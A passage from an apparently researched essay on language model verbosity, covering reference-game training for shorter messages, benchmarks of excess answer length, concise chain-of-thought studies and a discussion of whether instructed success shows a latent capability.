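Neither model saw a reference game during training, but both shortened their messages in the word-based game under the ordinary prompt. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's became 14% shorter, from 48.4 to 41.6. By the end, both added or substituted fewer than one word per message on average. Their accuracy started slightly below that of the original models but rose to nearly match it as the messages became shorter.

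The trained models were still much wordier than people. Human speakers who formed conventions ended with messages of 17.3 characters, while Gemma's final messages were 1.8 times as long and Llama's were 2.4 times as long. In one game chosen to show success, Gemma first described a bowl by its shape, its colour and its size relative to the plates and the pot, and later called it "the round thing". It also shortened its description of a butter dish to "the square thing", but lengthened it again in the last round. In less successful games, the trained models repeated their first message, gave a description that fitted several items or occasionally described the wrong item.

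The trained models also referred back more concisely in the test based on official documents. The trained Gemma was more concise than the original in 121 cases, less concise in 45 and tied in 299. The trained Llama was more concise than the original in 135 cases, less concise in 46 and tied in 291. Excluding ties, Gemma was more concise than the human replies in 53% of cases, up from 40% before training, and Llama in 44%, up from 34%.

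General ability barely changed in Gemma and Llama. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines many kinds of task, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8. Hua and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that Nvidia had trained for maths and reasoning, which lost 6.3 points. One benchmark could miss some kinds of damage, but training the models to be brief does not seem to have made them much worse at everything else.

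The most informative result comes from a simpler version of the training, in which Hua and colleagues trained the models to predict the scripts' shorter lines in the ordinary way, without rejected versions or the marker. In the game, these models kept copying their first description instead of shortening it. They also did slightly worse on the document test than the original models.

This may explain why a behaviour can be common in pretraining text yet not appear by default. In ordinary next-token training, the short phrase is a small part of each line, and nothing shows the model that the longer phrase would have been worse. A preference pair isolates the difference between the two phrases. The result suggests that more examples of the same kind would not be enough, but it does not rule out imitation, since the training was brief and used only two small models.

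### Training on simulated games

Vaduguru and colleagues needed no human examples of shortening. They had a speaker model and a listener model, both based on the pretrained Gemma 3 12B, play 500 simulated games, each with four photographs and five rounds. At every turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each. The researchers preferred the shortest description that led to a correct guess over every description that was longer or had failed.

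Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a beach, the other three photographs also show dogs, and the game is in its third round. The speaker might produce these four descriptions.

| | Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "brown dog chasing a red ball on the sand" | 9 | correct |
| B | "dog with red ball" | 4 | correct |
| C | "dog" | 1 | wrong |
| D | "brown dog near the water" | 5 | wrong |

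C is the shortest but fails, so B wins. The rule produces three training pairs: B over A because A is longer, B over C because C fails, and B over D because D is longer and also fails. If no description had succeeded, the turn would have produced no pairs. One of the four descriptions, chosen at random, then becomes part of the game's history.

The shortest description that works tends to get shorter as the game goes on, because the listener can see the earlier rounds. In the first round, "dog with red ball" might fail if two of the dogs have something red nearby. By the third round, the listener has seen a fuller description of the same picture and can recognise the short version. The rule can therefore lead the model to shorten its descriptions over time without ever comparing them with those from earlier rounds.

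This works only if the listener cannot guess correctly just by matching words to picture labels. Vaduguru and colleagues therefore showed it the pictures again in a new order before each guess. This change initially made the listener much less accurate, so they trained it further on games made from unrelated captions.

The researchers tested the trained speaker on new pictures with human listeners. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while the listeners' success rose by 15% according to the paper's abstract, or 16% according to its introduction. A separate model for tangrams shortened its messages by 29%, and success rose by 27%. In the last round, listeners also responded faster to the trained speakers than to the other models. The trained speakers dropped mostly function words, as people do.

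The size of the effect depends on the model. With Pixtral, another open model, the same method shortened messages by only 13%, from 8.95 to 7.74 words, in games with a GPT-5-mini listener. People responded faster to the trained photograph speaker but did not clearly prefer it to the other models when asked.

Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers on success or brevity alone. In the example with the dogs, a rule that rewards only success ranks A and B equally, above C and D. A rule that rewards only brevity ranks C first, although "dog" fits all four pictures.

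| What the training rewarded | Message length | Listener accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success and brevity | fell by 41% with photographs | rose over the game |
| Success only | rose by 7% | higher, with much longer messages |
| Brevity only | short | near chance |

The speaker trained only for success reused its earlier wording but repeated whole messages, much as GPT-5 did by default. It had learned that consistency helps the listener, but its training did not reward shorter messages. The researchers tested the brevity-only speaker with artificial listeners, not people, but a speaker that says "dog" in a game with many dogs would fail with people too.

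These results strongly support the idea that ordinary training does not reward forming conventions. All the speaker models in the photograph task started from the same pretrained model, and the one trained for both success and brevity learned to form conventions without any human examples of them. Hua and colleagues got some of the same behaviour from human examples alone, so the results do not show that every model needs a penalty for length in its training. But those examples came from people, for whom longer messages take more effort, and the preference pairs marked which phrase was better.

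### What the move from scripts to games suggests

Vaduguru and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kind of game, so their results show that models can learn the behaviour, but not how much of it they had before training. Training on television scripts is more informative on this point because the scripts differ so much from the test. They contain no set of four competing items and no reports of whether a listener guessed correctly. To shorten a description in the game without losing accuracy, a model has to recognise the item, find its earlier description and choose which words to keep. The scripts give little practice in telling similar items apart for a listener, so the models probably had much of that skill already, and training may mainly have changed how they used it.

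The scripts did, however, give the models thousands of examples of the pattern the game measures, a long phrase followed by a shorter one. The models could have learned this pattern and then applied it to a new task. The transfer was also easy to lose. When Hua and colleagues used the preference pairs without the marker or the first stage, Gemma did slightly better on the document test than with the full method, but its messages in the game got longer and its accuracy fell by up to 8%. Llama's wording became less stable. If training had switched on a complete ability, success in the game should have depended less on these details.

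A useful control would be to train the same models on reversed pairs, in which later mentions are longer than the first. If their messages in the game then lengthened as readily as they shortened after the original training, the transfer would show that models can generalise almost any rule about repeated mentions. If shortening transferred much more easily than lengthening, that would be better evidence that the models were already inclined to shorten.

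## Brevity on request in everyday answers and written reasoning

Language models are often wordy by default when they answer everyday questions and when they write out their reasoning, but a plain request for brevity usually works better in these cases than in reference games. A model can answer a single question briefly without remembering how it described something earlier. The reasoning that many models write before answering has no listener to adapt to, and it is too short only if the model then gets the answer wrong.

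### How much longer answers are than they need to be

To judge whether chatbot answers are longer than necessary, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts. For each prompt they wrote a "minimal sufficient" answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. They shortened the answers in internal review, and revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was enough.

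The prompts include 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 give the model almost nothing to work with, such as "help" or the number 1, so the minimal answer is usually a request for clarification. If a model's reply has $L$ characters and the minimal answer has $B$, the excess is

$$\max(0,\; L - B).$$

The minimal answer to the question about the largest planet in the solar system is "Jupiter", so the reply "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 43 excess characters. Borisov and colleagues take the median excess for each of the three kinds of prompt and average the medians.

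Their leaderboard has 76 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning on and off. They used no system prompt and did not ask for brevity. These are eight of the entries.

| Model | Average excess (characters) | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
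| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Answering a factual question in a full sentence produces an excess of roughly 50 characters, which few users would mind. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much wordier when the prompt was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number 42, listed facts about it, including that it is the atomic number of molybdenum and Jackie Robinson's shirt number.

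GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of these models, was the briefest. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21 and could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). Developers can change this behaviour quickly. The average excess of the GLM models fell from 1,427 characters in version 4.5 to 66 in version 4.7, and OpenAI's main models became briefer between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

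YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, and it has no human scores for comparison. It measures only default behaviour, so finding an elicitation gap would require rerunning the same prompts with a request to be brief.

### Models that stay wordy when asked to be brief

In an older study, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to answer questions as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. The questions had correct answers of no more than three words, and any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

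By this strict standard, Llama 3 70B was verbose least often, in 13.6% of its replies. Zhang and colleagues report a highest rate of 74.2%, for Mistral 7B, but that model's results on the five datasets average 53.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, and the 50.4% given for it in the abstract is its result on one dataset.

Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to people hesitating when they are unsure. Some models repeated the question, and others listed several guesses. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. The researchers measured uncertainty in four models and found that it was generally higher when replies were longer.

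Verbose replies were also less accurate. They contained a smaller share of the words in the correct answer, by 12 percentage points on average, even though a longer reply has more chances to include those words. Wordiness may not have caused the errors, because a hard question could make a model both wrong and wordy. In that case, shortening the reply would not correct it.

The models in this study are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. The results are evidence that a plain request for brevity could fail in 2024, but they can't be used to estimate how often such requests fail today.

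### Asking for a short answer or forcing the model to stop

Developers can also shorten answers without asking the model to be brief, by changing decoding, the step that turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into text. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction with a change to decoding on 330 questions, using three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B).

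The instruction asked for a complete answer of no more than about 200 words. The decoding method raises the score $z_t$ of the stop token, which ends the answer, at each step $t$:

$$\tilde z_t = z_t + b_t\, g_t\, w\, \ell_t\, m_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the gap between the stop token's score and the highest token score, so the stop token reaches the highest score when the other factors multiply to 1. The factor $\ell_t$ grows from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer, $g_t$ depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token, and $w$ is 1.1. The gate $b_t$ is 1 where an answer could properly end, such as after a full sentence or a closed code block, and 0 elsewhere. With these settings, the method takes effect only after about 380 tokens.

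| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Tokens saved | Judged incomplete | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.42 | – | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| Instruction alone | 8.07 | 45.3% | 22.0% | 0.6% |
| Decoding alone, no gate | 7.51 | 32.6% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Decoding alone, with gate | 8.22 | 19.8% | 21.7% | 0.3% |
| Instruction and decoding with gate | 8.04 | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The instruction alone achieved almost all of the savings. A model given the limit in advance can plan a shorter answer, whereas the decoding method can only end the answer the model was already writing. When Mistral was asked for five examples of a fallacy, decoding without the gate stopped it midway through the third, after 390 tokens. With the instruction and the gate, it gave all five in 421 tokens, down from 618 by default.

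The instruction cut token use by 68.4% with Qwen but only 17.5% with Mistral. The change to decoding raised Mistral's reduction to 23.1% and barely changed Qwen's.

It is less clear how much content the shorter answers lost. Phi-4, another model used to judge completeness, reported missing parts more often than a human reader did. In a manual check of 24 answers from the combined method, none was incomplete. However, the small drop in quality suggests that the instruction did some harm. A fixed limit can also lengthen short answers. On one maths question, Mistral's answer grew from 183 tokens to 260 under the combined method, perhaps because the model treated 200 words as a target.

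### Shorter written reasoning

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is different because the model uses the text to work out its answer. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tests 31 instructions, most of them meant to shorten the reasoning. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on 500 multiple-choice maths problems.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
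|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Give only the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |

Telling GPT-4o to be concise cut its token use by 29%, and telling it to ignore grammar cut it by 68%. In both cases, accuracy fell so little that the difference could be chance. Llama's accuracy fell more under the stricter instructions, and all three models did much worse without any reasoning. Other models may respond less well even to a mild request. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts worked inconsistently across moderately sized models on school maths problems and reduced some models' accuracy.

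More specific instructions can save more tokens. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) shows that a prompt called Chain of Draft limits each step to five words. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), this can reduce reasoning to as little as 7.6% of its usual length. Another method has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs, then answer it within that budget. This saves about two thirds of the reasoning tokens in maths, with a small loss of accuracy, but a budget that is too tight can backfire.

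Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity", a minimum length of reasoning that a given model needs. If $\tau_i$ is this minimum for question $i$ and $t$ is the length of the model's output, the model is right when

$$t \geq \tau_i.$$

On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with every prompt that produced a response longer than about 53 tokens and wrong with every prompt that produced a shorter one, apart from two exceptions. Across models and datasets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified at least 89.8% of outcomes on average. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same outcomes they tested it on. Questions that a model always gets right also raise the figure, because any low threshold fits them.

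Using one instruction for every question is wasteful because some questions need fewer tokens than others. On a set of competition problems, "be concise" reduced GPT-4o's average output from 635 tokens to 505. Lee and colleagues estimate that an ideal method, which used only as many tokens as each question needed, could average 172.

Length alone does not make an answer right. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), researchers gave four models concise and wordy versions of the same reasoning. The wordy version helped all four on school maths, but padding the concise version to the same length with fluent filler did not bring the same benefit. On commonsense questions, the wordy version made two of the models worse. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for models that accept images. One that wrote about 60 tokens per answer without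 reasoning was no more accurate than one that wrote about 30.

### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

How much a model can safely cut depends on the difficulty of the problem. *ConciseHint* (2025) tested an instruction telling Qwen3-4B to adapt the length of its answer to the complexity of the question. On school maths problems, the instruction reduced output by 47%, from 2,381 tokens to 1,263. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition for school students, it reduced output by only 8%, from 11,634 tokens to 10,755. Accuracy on AIME barely changed (64.3% to 63.7%) because the model kept most of its reasoning.

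A hard token limit removes that choice. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.4% on a set of competition problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 82.2% with a limit of 4,000. With a limit of 1,000, all six models in the study scored zero on AIME.

Stopping a model partway can be worse than not letting it reason at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, at half its usual token budget, got 17% of problems right when its reasoning was incomplete and 53% when it wrote no reasoning. Similarly, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, which had learned to reason at length, from 72.2% to 53.5% on basic maths. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 379 tokens, so basic maths evidently did not require long reasoning.

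Training can teach a model to use less. One approach is to state a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it. *CODA* (2026) gives the reward for a model called L1 as

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - 0.0003\,|n - \ell|,$$

where $n$ is the requested number of tokens and $\ell$ is the number the model uses. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore costs 0.3.

*Concise-9B* (2026) offers the best evidence about which reasoning is unnecessary. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to be concise, which cut its average reasoning from 12,643 tokens to 8,229. About 86% of the reduction came from text that the original model wrote after its answer was already fixed. The trained model also solved more hard problems with the same amount of reasoning. It solved 930, while the original solved 866 when its answer was taken at the point where the trained model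 had stopped, and 934 when it was allowed to finish. However, when both models could use up to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer hard problems than the original, so some of the long reasoning was useful.

Brevity can apparently improve accuracy too. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. When he limited answers to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension, the large models' accuracy on these problems rose by 26.3 percentage points. But he had selected the problems because large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have corrected some of the errors. Testing a similar prompt without a word limit would show how much of the gain came from brevity. The limit did not help large models catch up with small ones on reading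 comprehension, where a model may have to combine several sentences of a passage.

### Why a plain request does more here than in the games

When someone asks for the capital of a country, "be brief" means the same thing every time, and the model can comply in a single message. In the photograph game, the model also had to judge what the listener still needed in each round and keep its wording stable. General requests for brevity did not get it to do both.

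Simply asking a model to be brief is enough for most simple questions, and for routine maths if the model is capable. This is less reliable with models that follow instructions poorly, such as Mistral 7B, and may be less reliable when a model is unsure of the answer.

Excessive brevity also has different consequences in reference games and in written reasoning. A listener who does not understand "dark round basket" can ask which one the speaker means, if the game allows it. When a model leaves out a step in its written reasoning, nobody can ask for it, and the model may reach a wrong answer without any sign that something is missing. A limit that works on easy questions is therefore risky on hard ones.

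### What developers offer

Developers have good reason to control reasoning and replies separately. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that when Mistral AI trained a chat model on more long reasoning, its science and maths scores improved, but its replies became full of backtracking and internal monologue.

OpenAI has separate settings for the length of answers and for reasoning. In the GPT-5 series, developers can set verbosity to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes this setting as a hint to the model and recommends using it instead of rewriting prompts. OpenAI's developer reference lists reasoning effort settings from "none" to "max".

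Anthropic's main control is a setting called effort, which *Effort*, a page in its developer documentation, describes as affecting every token a model writes, including the reply. According to Anthropic's advice for individual models, however, effort "barely changes" the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, and changing it does not reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic recommends asking for the desired length in the prompt instead. Its *migration guide* adds that Opus 5 gives longer replies by default than Opus 4.8, and suggests this wording for developers who want shorter ones: "Provide concise, focused responses. Skip non-essential context, and keep examples minimal."

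None of these pages gives measurements of how much a setting or a prompt shortens replies. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, report that the verbosity setting reaches the model as a line of text with a number from 1 to 10. If they are right, the setting is a kind of instruction. One user found that "low" had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, and another suggested asking directly for one sentence of at most 15 words.

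## Does success under instruction show a latent capability?

A plain request is usually enough to shorten an ordinary answer, while reference games require a more detailed procedure. In both cases the model does something it did not do by default, but this does not by itself show that it could do so all along. Zeng and colleagues attribute the short labels in their June 2026 basket games to "prompt compliance rather than spontaneous adaptation", but they also write that the behaviour is "within reach" of the models. Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as an ability.

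### Capability, disposition and instruction-following

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need it too. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They still drop their toys, perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone calls this kind of obstacle a performance constraint. Other failures reflect missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English cannot understand a sentence in Mandarin.

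The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a definition of capability for language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from the definition they think most people in machine learning use without stating it, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. This definition is too generous. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, a model that replies 57 is right, but it has not added the numbers.

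Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model must be trying to do the task. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, and they don't claim that models have intentions. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Researchers can check whether a model is trying by varying the input. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model in the example fails the first check because it would still reply 57.

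For a set of conditions $B$, the success rate that a benchmark reports then has two sources:

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid B) = \Pr(\text{try}\mid B)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{try}, B) + \Pr(\text{no try}\mid B)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{no try}, B).$$

A capability requires $\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{try}, B)$, the probability that the model succeeds when it tries under conditions $B$, to be high for at least one $B$. A model can also succeed by coincidence, without trying. A disposition is what the model tends to do under particular conditions, including how often it tries. A latent capability is one the model has but seldom uses by default. When a capability is latent, elicitation methods such as better prompts, examples, tools and light training can raise the score without adding an ability.

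Different kinds of elicitation affect different parts of the formula. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples in a prompt help mainly by showing the model which task to attempt, while a request for step-by-step reasoning improves its chances of success once it attempts the task.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates instruction-following from task competence by giving a model the same input under two instructions, one asking for the usual task and the other for a clearly defined alternative. The usual correct answer counts as a failure under the second instruction, because the model has ignored what it was told to do. In a reference game, the equivalent would be to instruct a speaker to make its descriptions longer every round. If GPT-5.5 lengthened them as smoothly as it shortened them, its success at shortening would mostly show that it can follow a rule about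 length.

### The argument for a latent capability

The case for thinking that default behaviour understates these models has four steps:

1. When a prompt explains how, the model sends short, stable and accurate messages.
2. A prompt changes none of the model's weights, so it adds no ability.
3. The model therefore had the ability already.
4. This is the ability people use when they shorten descriptions unprompted.

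The first step of the argument, that models communicate efficiently when instructed to, holds for copies of one model playing together. In the last round, GPT-5.5 placed 97.5% of baskets correctly with labels of two or three words. The step holds less well when the listener is a person. Under a similar prompt, GPT-5's messages to people became as short as human ones, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still made many more mistakes than human pairs. Zeng and colleagues concluded from this that prompting a model to be concise is not enough to give a pair the benefits of common ground. So the argument has to be about an ability to communicate with a very similar partner, unless a better prompt or model closes the gap with people.

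The third step follows from the first two. The claims left to examine are that prompts add nothing and that people and models use the same ability.

### How much of the answer was in the prompt?

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt as one of the conditions under which someone tests it. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so on that definition it can't give a model a new capability. But it can produce a success that has little to do with the capability in question, as the message containing 57 did. Harding and Sharadin worry about such "gerrymandered" conditions, in which a model succeeds by repeating back information from its prompt.

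The explicit prompt in the basket game did not contain the labels, so GPT-5.5 had to look at twelve baskets and come up with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye" itself. It also passed a rough version of Harding and Sharadin's check. The baskets came in a new order every round, which should make no difference to a speaker who is describing them, and GPT-5.5 still used the right label for each. A harder version would add a second rectangular picnic basket halfway through. "Rect picnic" would then fit two baskets, and a speaker trying to single one out should change the label. The failures with "dark round basket" suggest that GPT-5.2, at least, might not always do so.

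The older open models give another reason to think the choice of words came from the model. Hua and Artzi also gave IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 detailed instructions, but both kept repeating their first descriptions. If the instructions had contained everything a speaker needs, any model that could follow simple instructions should have succeeded.

The prompt did, however, specify the timing, since it said that descriptions should get shorter in later rounds and end at one or two words. A speaker can follow that schedule by counting rounds, whatever the listener has understood. The schedule also came from the human results, because Jones and colleagues had tuned the original prompt to match them. When GPT-5's messages shortened at a human rate, the model was in effect reproducing a pattern the prompt had supplied, so this part of the success does resemble the 57.

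### Noticing that less will do

A speaker in a reference game has several things to do, and the explicit prompt takes over only some of them.

| Part of the task | People, with no instruction | GPT-5.5, with the explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a target from an earlier round | the speaker | the model |
| Find words that single it out | the speaker | the model |
| Notice that the listener now needs less | the speaker | mostly the prompt |
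| Decide when to stop shortening | the speaker, helped by the listener's reactions | the prompt |
| Give more detail after a misunderstanding | the speaker, helped by the listener's questions | partly the prompt, which allows longer labels if the partner keeps making mistakes |

The claim that people and models use the same ability is too strong. People who shorten a description unprompted first have to notice that a shorter one will do, but a model instructed to be brief does not have to work this out.

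A traveller in Budapest who speaks no Hungarian can book a room by reading the right sentence aloud from a phrasebook. Her success shows that she can find the right page and pronounce the words well enough. It doesn't show that she speaks Hungarian, because the phrasebook gave her the sentence. She would be stuck as soon as the receptionist asked an unexpected question.

GPT-5.5 did more than this traveller, because it had no list of labels to read from. It was more like a student who solves ten new quadratic equations using steps her teacher has written out for completing the square. The student must know some algebra, because a classmate who knew none would fail with the same steps. But the teacher chose the method. To find out whether the student recognises when to use it, the teacher would have to take the steps away and mix the equations with other kinds of problem.

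Someone who believes in the latent capability can accept all this and still maintain that the student can do algebra and that the model can pick out the words that distinguish one basket from seventeen others. That may be the skill that matters to a user who can write a detailed prompt. It also helps developers, since a model that can already produce good short labels only needs to learn when to use them. The training results are consistent with this, although they don't prove it.

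The defender could go further and argue that the model can also notice, but has no reason to act on what it notices. Hua and Artzi's results offer a little evidence for this. Their hint about changing information needs was enough to make GPT-4 and Claude start shortening their messages, although the models had to work out for themselves that the listener would need less information, not more. There are many possible prompts between no hint and a full procedure, and the shortest one that works would show how much the model can supply on its own. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability through training could measure how hard it is to elicit.

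Firestone recommends placing humanlike constraints on machines, or machinelike ones on people, before drawing conclusions from a difference in behaviour. To test why people shorten their descriptions, researchers could give human speakers a button that resends the previous description without any typing. If most people kept pressing the button, their usual shortening would depend heavily on the effort of typing, and a model's failure to shorten would look less like a missing ability. If people still shortened their descriptions to spare the listener, the difference between people and models would be harder to attribute to typing effort.

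### A second case: GPT-5 and unwanted advice

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from a cleaner experiment on emotional support. It scored 49 models in three-turn conversations, with GPT-5.5 playing the user and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge. One of its nine scales, from 1 to 10, measures whether a model holds back advice when the user wants someone to listen. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this scale than GPT-4.1 (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, which obscures the larger drop.

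Huang and colleagues then ran 30 scenarios, both with their ordinary support prompt and with that prompt plus an instruction to reflect and validate what the user said and not to give advice unless asked. The instruction raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without it. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had suppressed GPT-5's ability to listen but had not removed it, because a single instruction could not restore an ability that was gone.

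The experiment is an important improvement on the basket comparison because only the instruction changed. The size of the effect is less certain. When GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 judged the same conversations, they found gains of 1.67 and 1.50 points, on average about 46% of the original figure. Huang and colleagues explain that Claude scored GPT-5's default replies unusually low. Higher scores for those replies would also shrink the apparent fall from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's small gain is a weak control because the model already scored above 8 and had little room to improve.

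Even the smaller gains show that GPT-5 can write replies that reflect a person's feelings without offering solutions. It is less clear that they show restraint, meaning an ability to recognise when advice is unwelcome. The instruction describes almost exactly what the scale measures, so in conversations where the user wants to be heard, a model that never gave unrequested advice would score very well without having to judge whether advice was welcome. If a user describing a lonely week mentioned in passing that they had stopped taking their heart medication, a model that was only applying the rule would not bring up the medication, as a good listener would. Scenarios like this, with a milder instruction to give advice only when it would help, would test whether the model can judge when to advise as well as whether it can hold back.

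The word "suppressed" also goes beyond the evidence. Huang and colleagues compared two released models and did not follow one model through a stage of training, so they cannot show that GPT-5 ever listened by default. They hypothesize that training for helpfulness went too far and made the model solve problems when it should have listened. The later GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points without special instructions, which shows at least that the default can change between releases.

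Other researchers have drawn more cautious conclusions from this kind of test. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that when three models were explicitly asked for a type of solution missing from their ordinary answers, they produced it in 80% to 87% of trials. The researchers took this as a sign that the models knew about such solutions, but warned that the method has limits as a general measure of capability. They added the 90 trials after the main study, without registering a plan in advance.

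### When a test demands more than the ability it measures

Psychologists who study children have long faced the problem that a child may have an ability but fail a test of it because she misunderstood the question or had to remember too much at once. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra difficulties task demands and looked for their effects in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining.

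Hu and Frank tested the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. One problem stated that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and asked for the price of the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, they checked only whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong answer. They ran a similar comparison on number patterns. For grammar and word prediction, they compared reading the model's probabilities directly with asking it a question in words.

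For tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}},$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the model's accuracies under the less and more demanding methods. The gap was generally larger in smaller models. The relationship was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. The less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

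Hu and Frank stress that a test with fewer demands is purer, though not necessarily easier, because it removes difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, replacing a word problem with plain sums removes a demand but leaves the arithmetic as hard as before, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier.

Whether the explicit prompt is a fair test depends on which ability is being tested. If the ability is finding a short label that works, the instruction improves the test, because the model no longer has to guess that the researchers want short labels. If the ability is noticing that a partner needs less information, the instruction makes the test easier, because the model is given part of what it should have worked out itself.

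*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) had already raised doubts about what prompts measure. It compared two ways of testing what a model knows about language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether the model gives a higher probability to "are" or "is", or can show the model the phrase and ask which word is likely to come next. The second method also tests whether the model can report its prediction. Across four experiments with six models, measuring probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as asking. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

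Hu and Levy propose that a model's competence lies in its probabilities, and its performance in its replies to prompts. They contrast this with the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a language model's errors directly reflect its competence. As Hu and Levy read him, he reasons that a person may recover from a slip with more time, whereas a model always computes the same probabilities for the same text. They point out that examples in the prompt or written reasoning can correct a model's errors. That is a good answer to the claim that more resources never help, although the examples may also teach the model something.

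In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether four open models represent what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing an external record. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the models' internal states, recorded before the models replied. The probes sorted requests into eight classes with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words, even with four examples.

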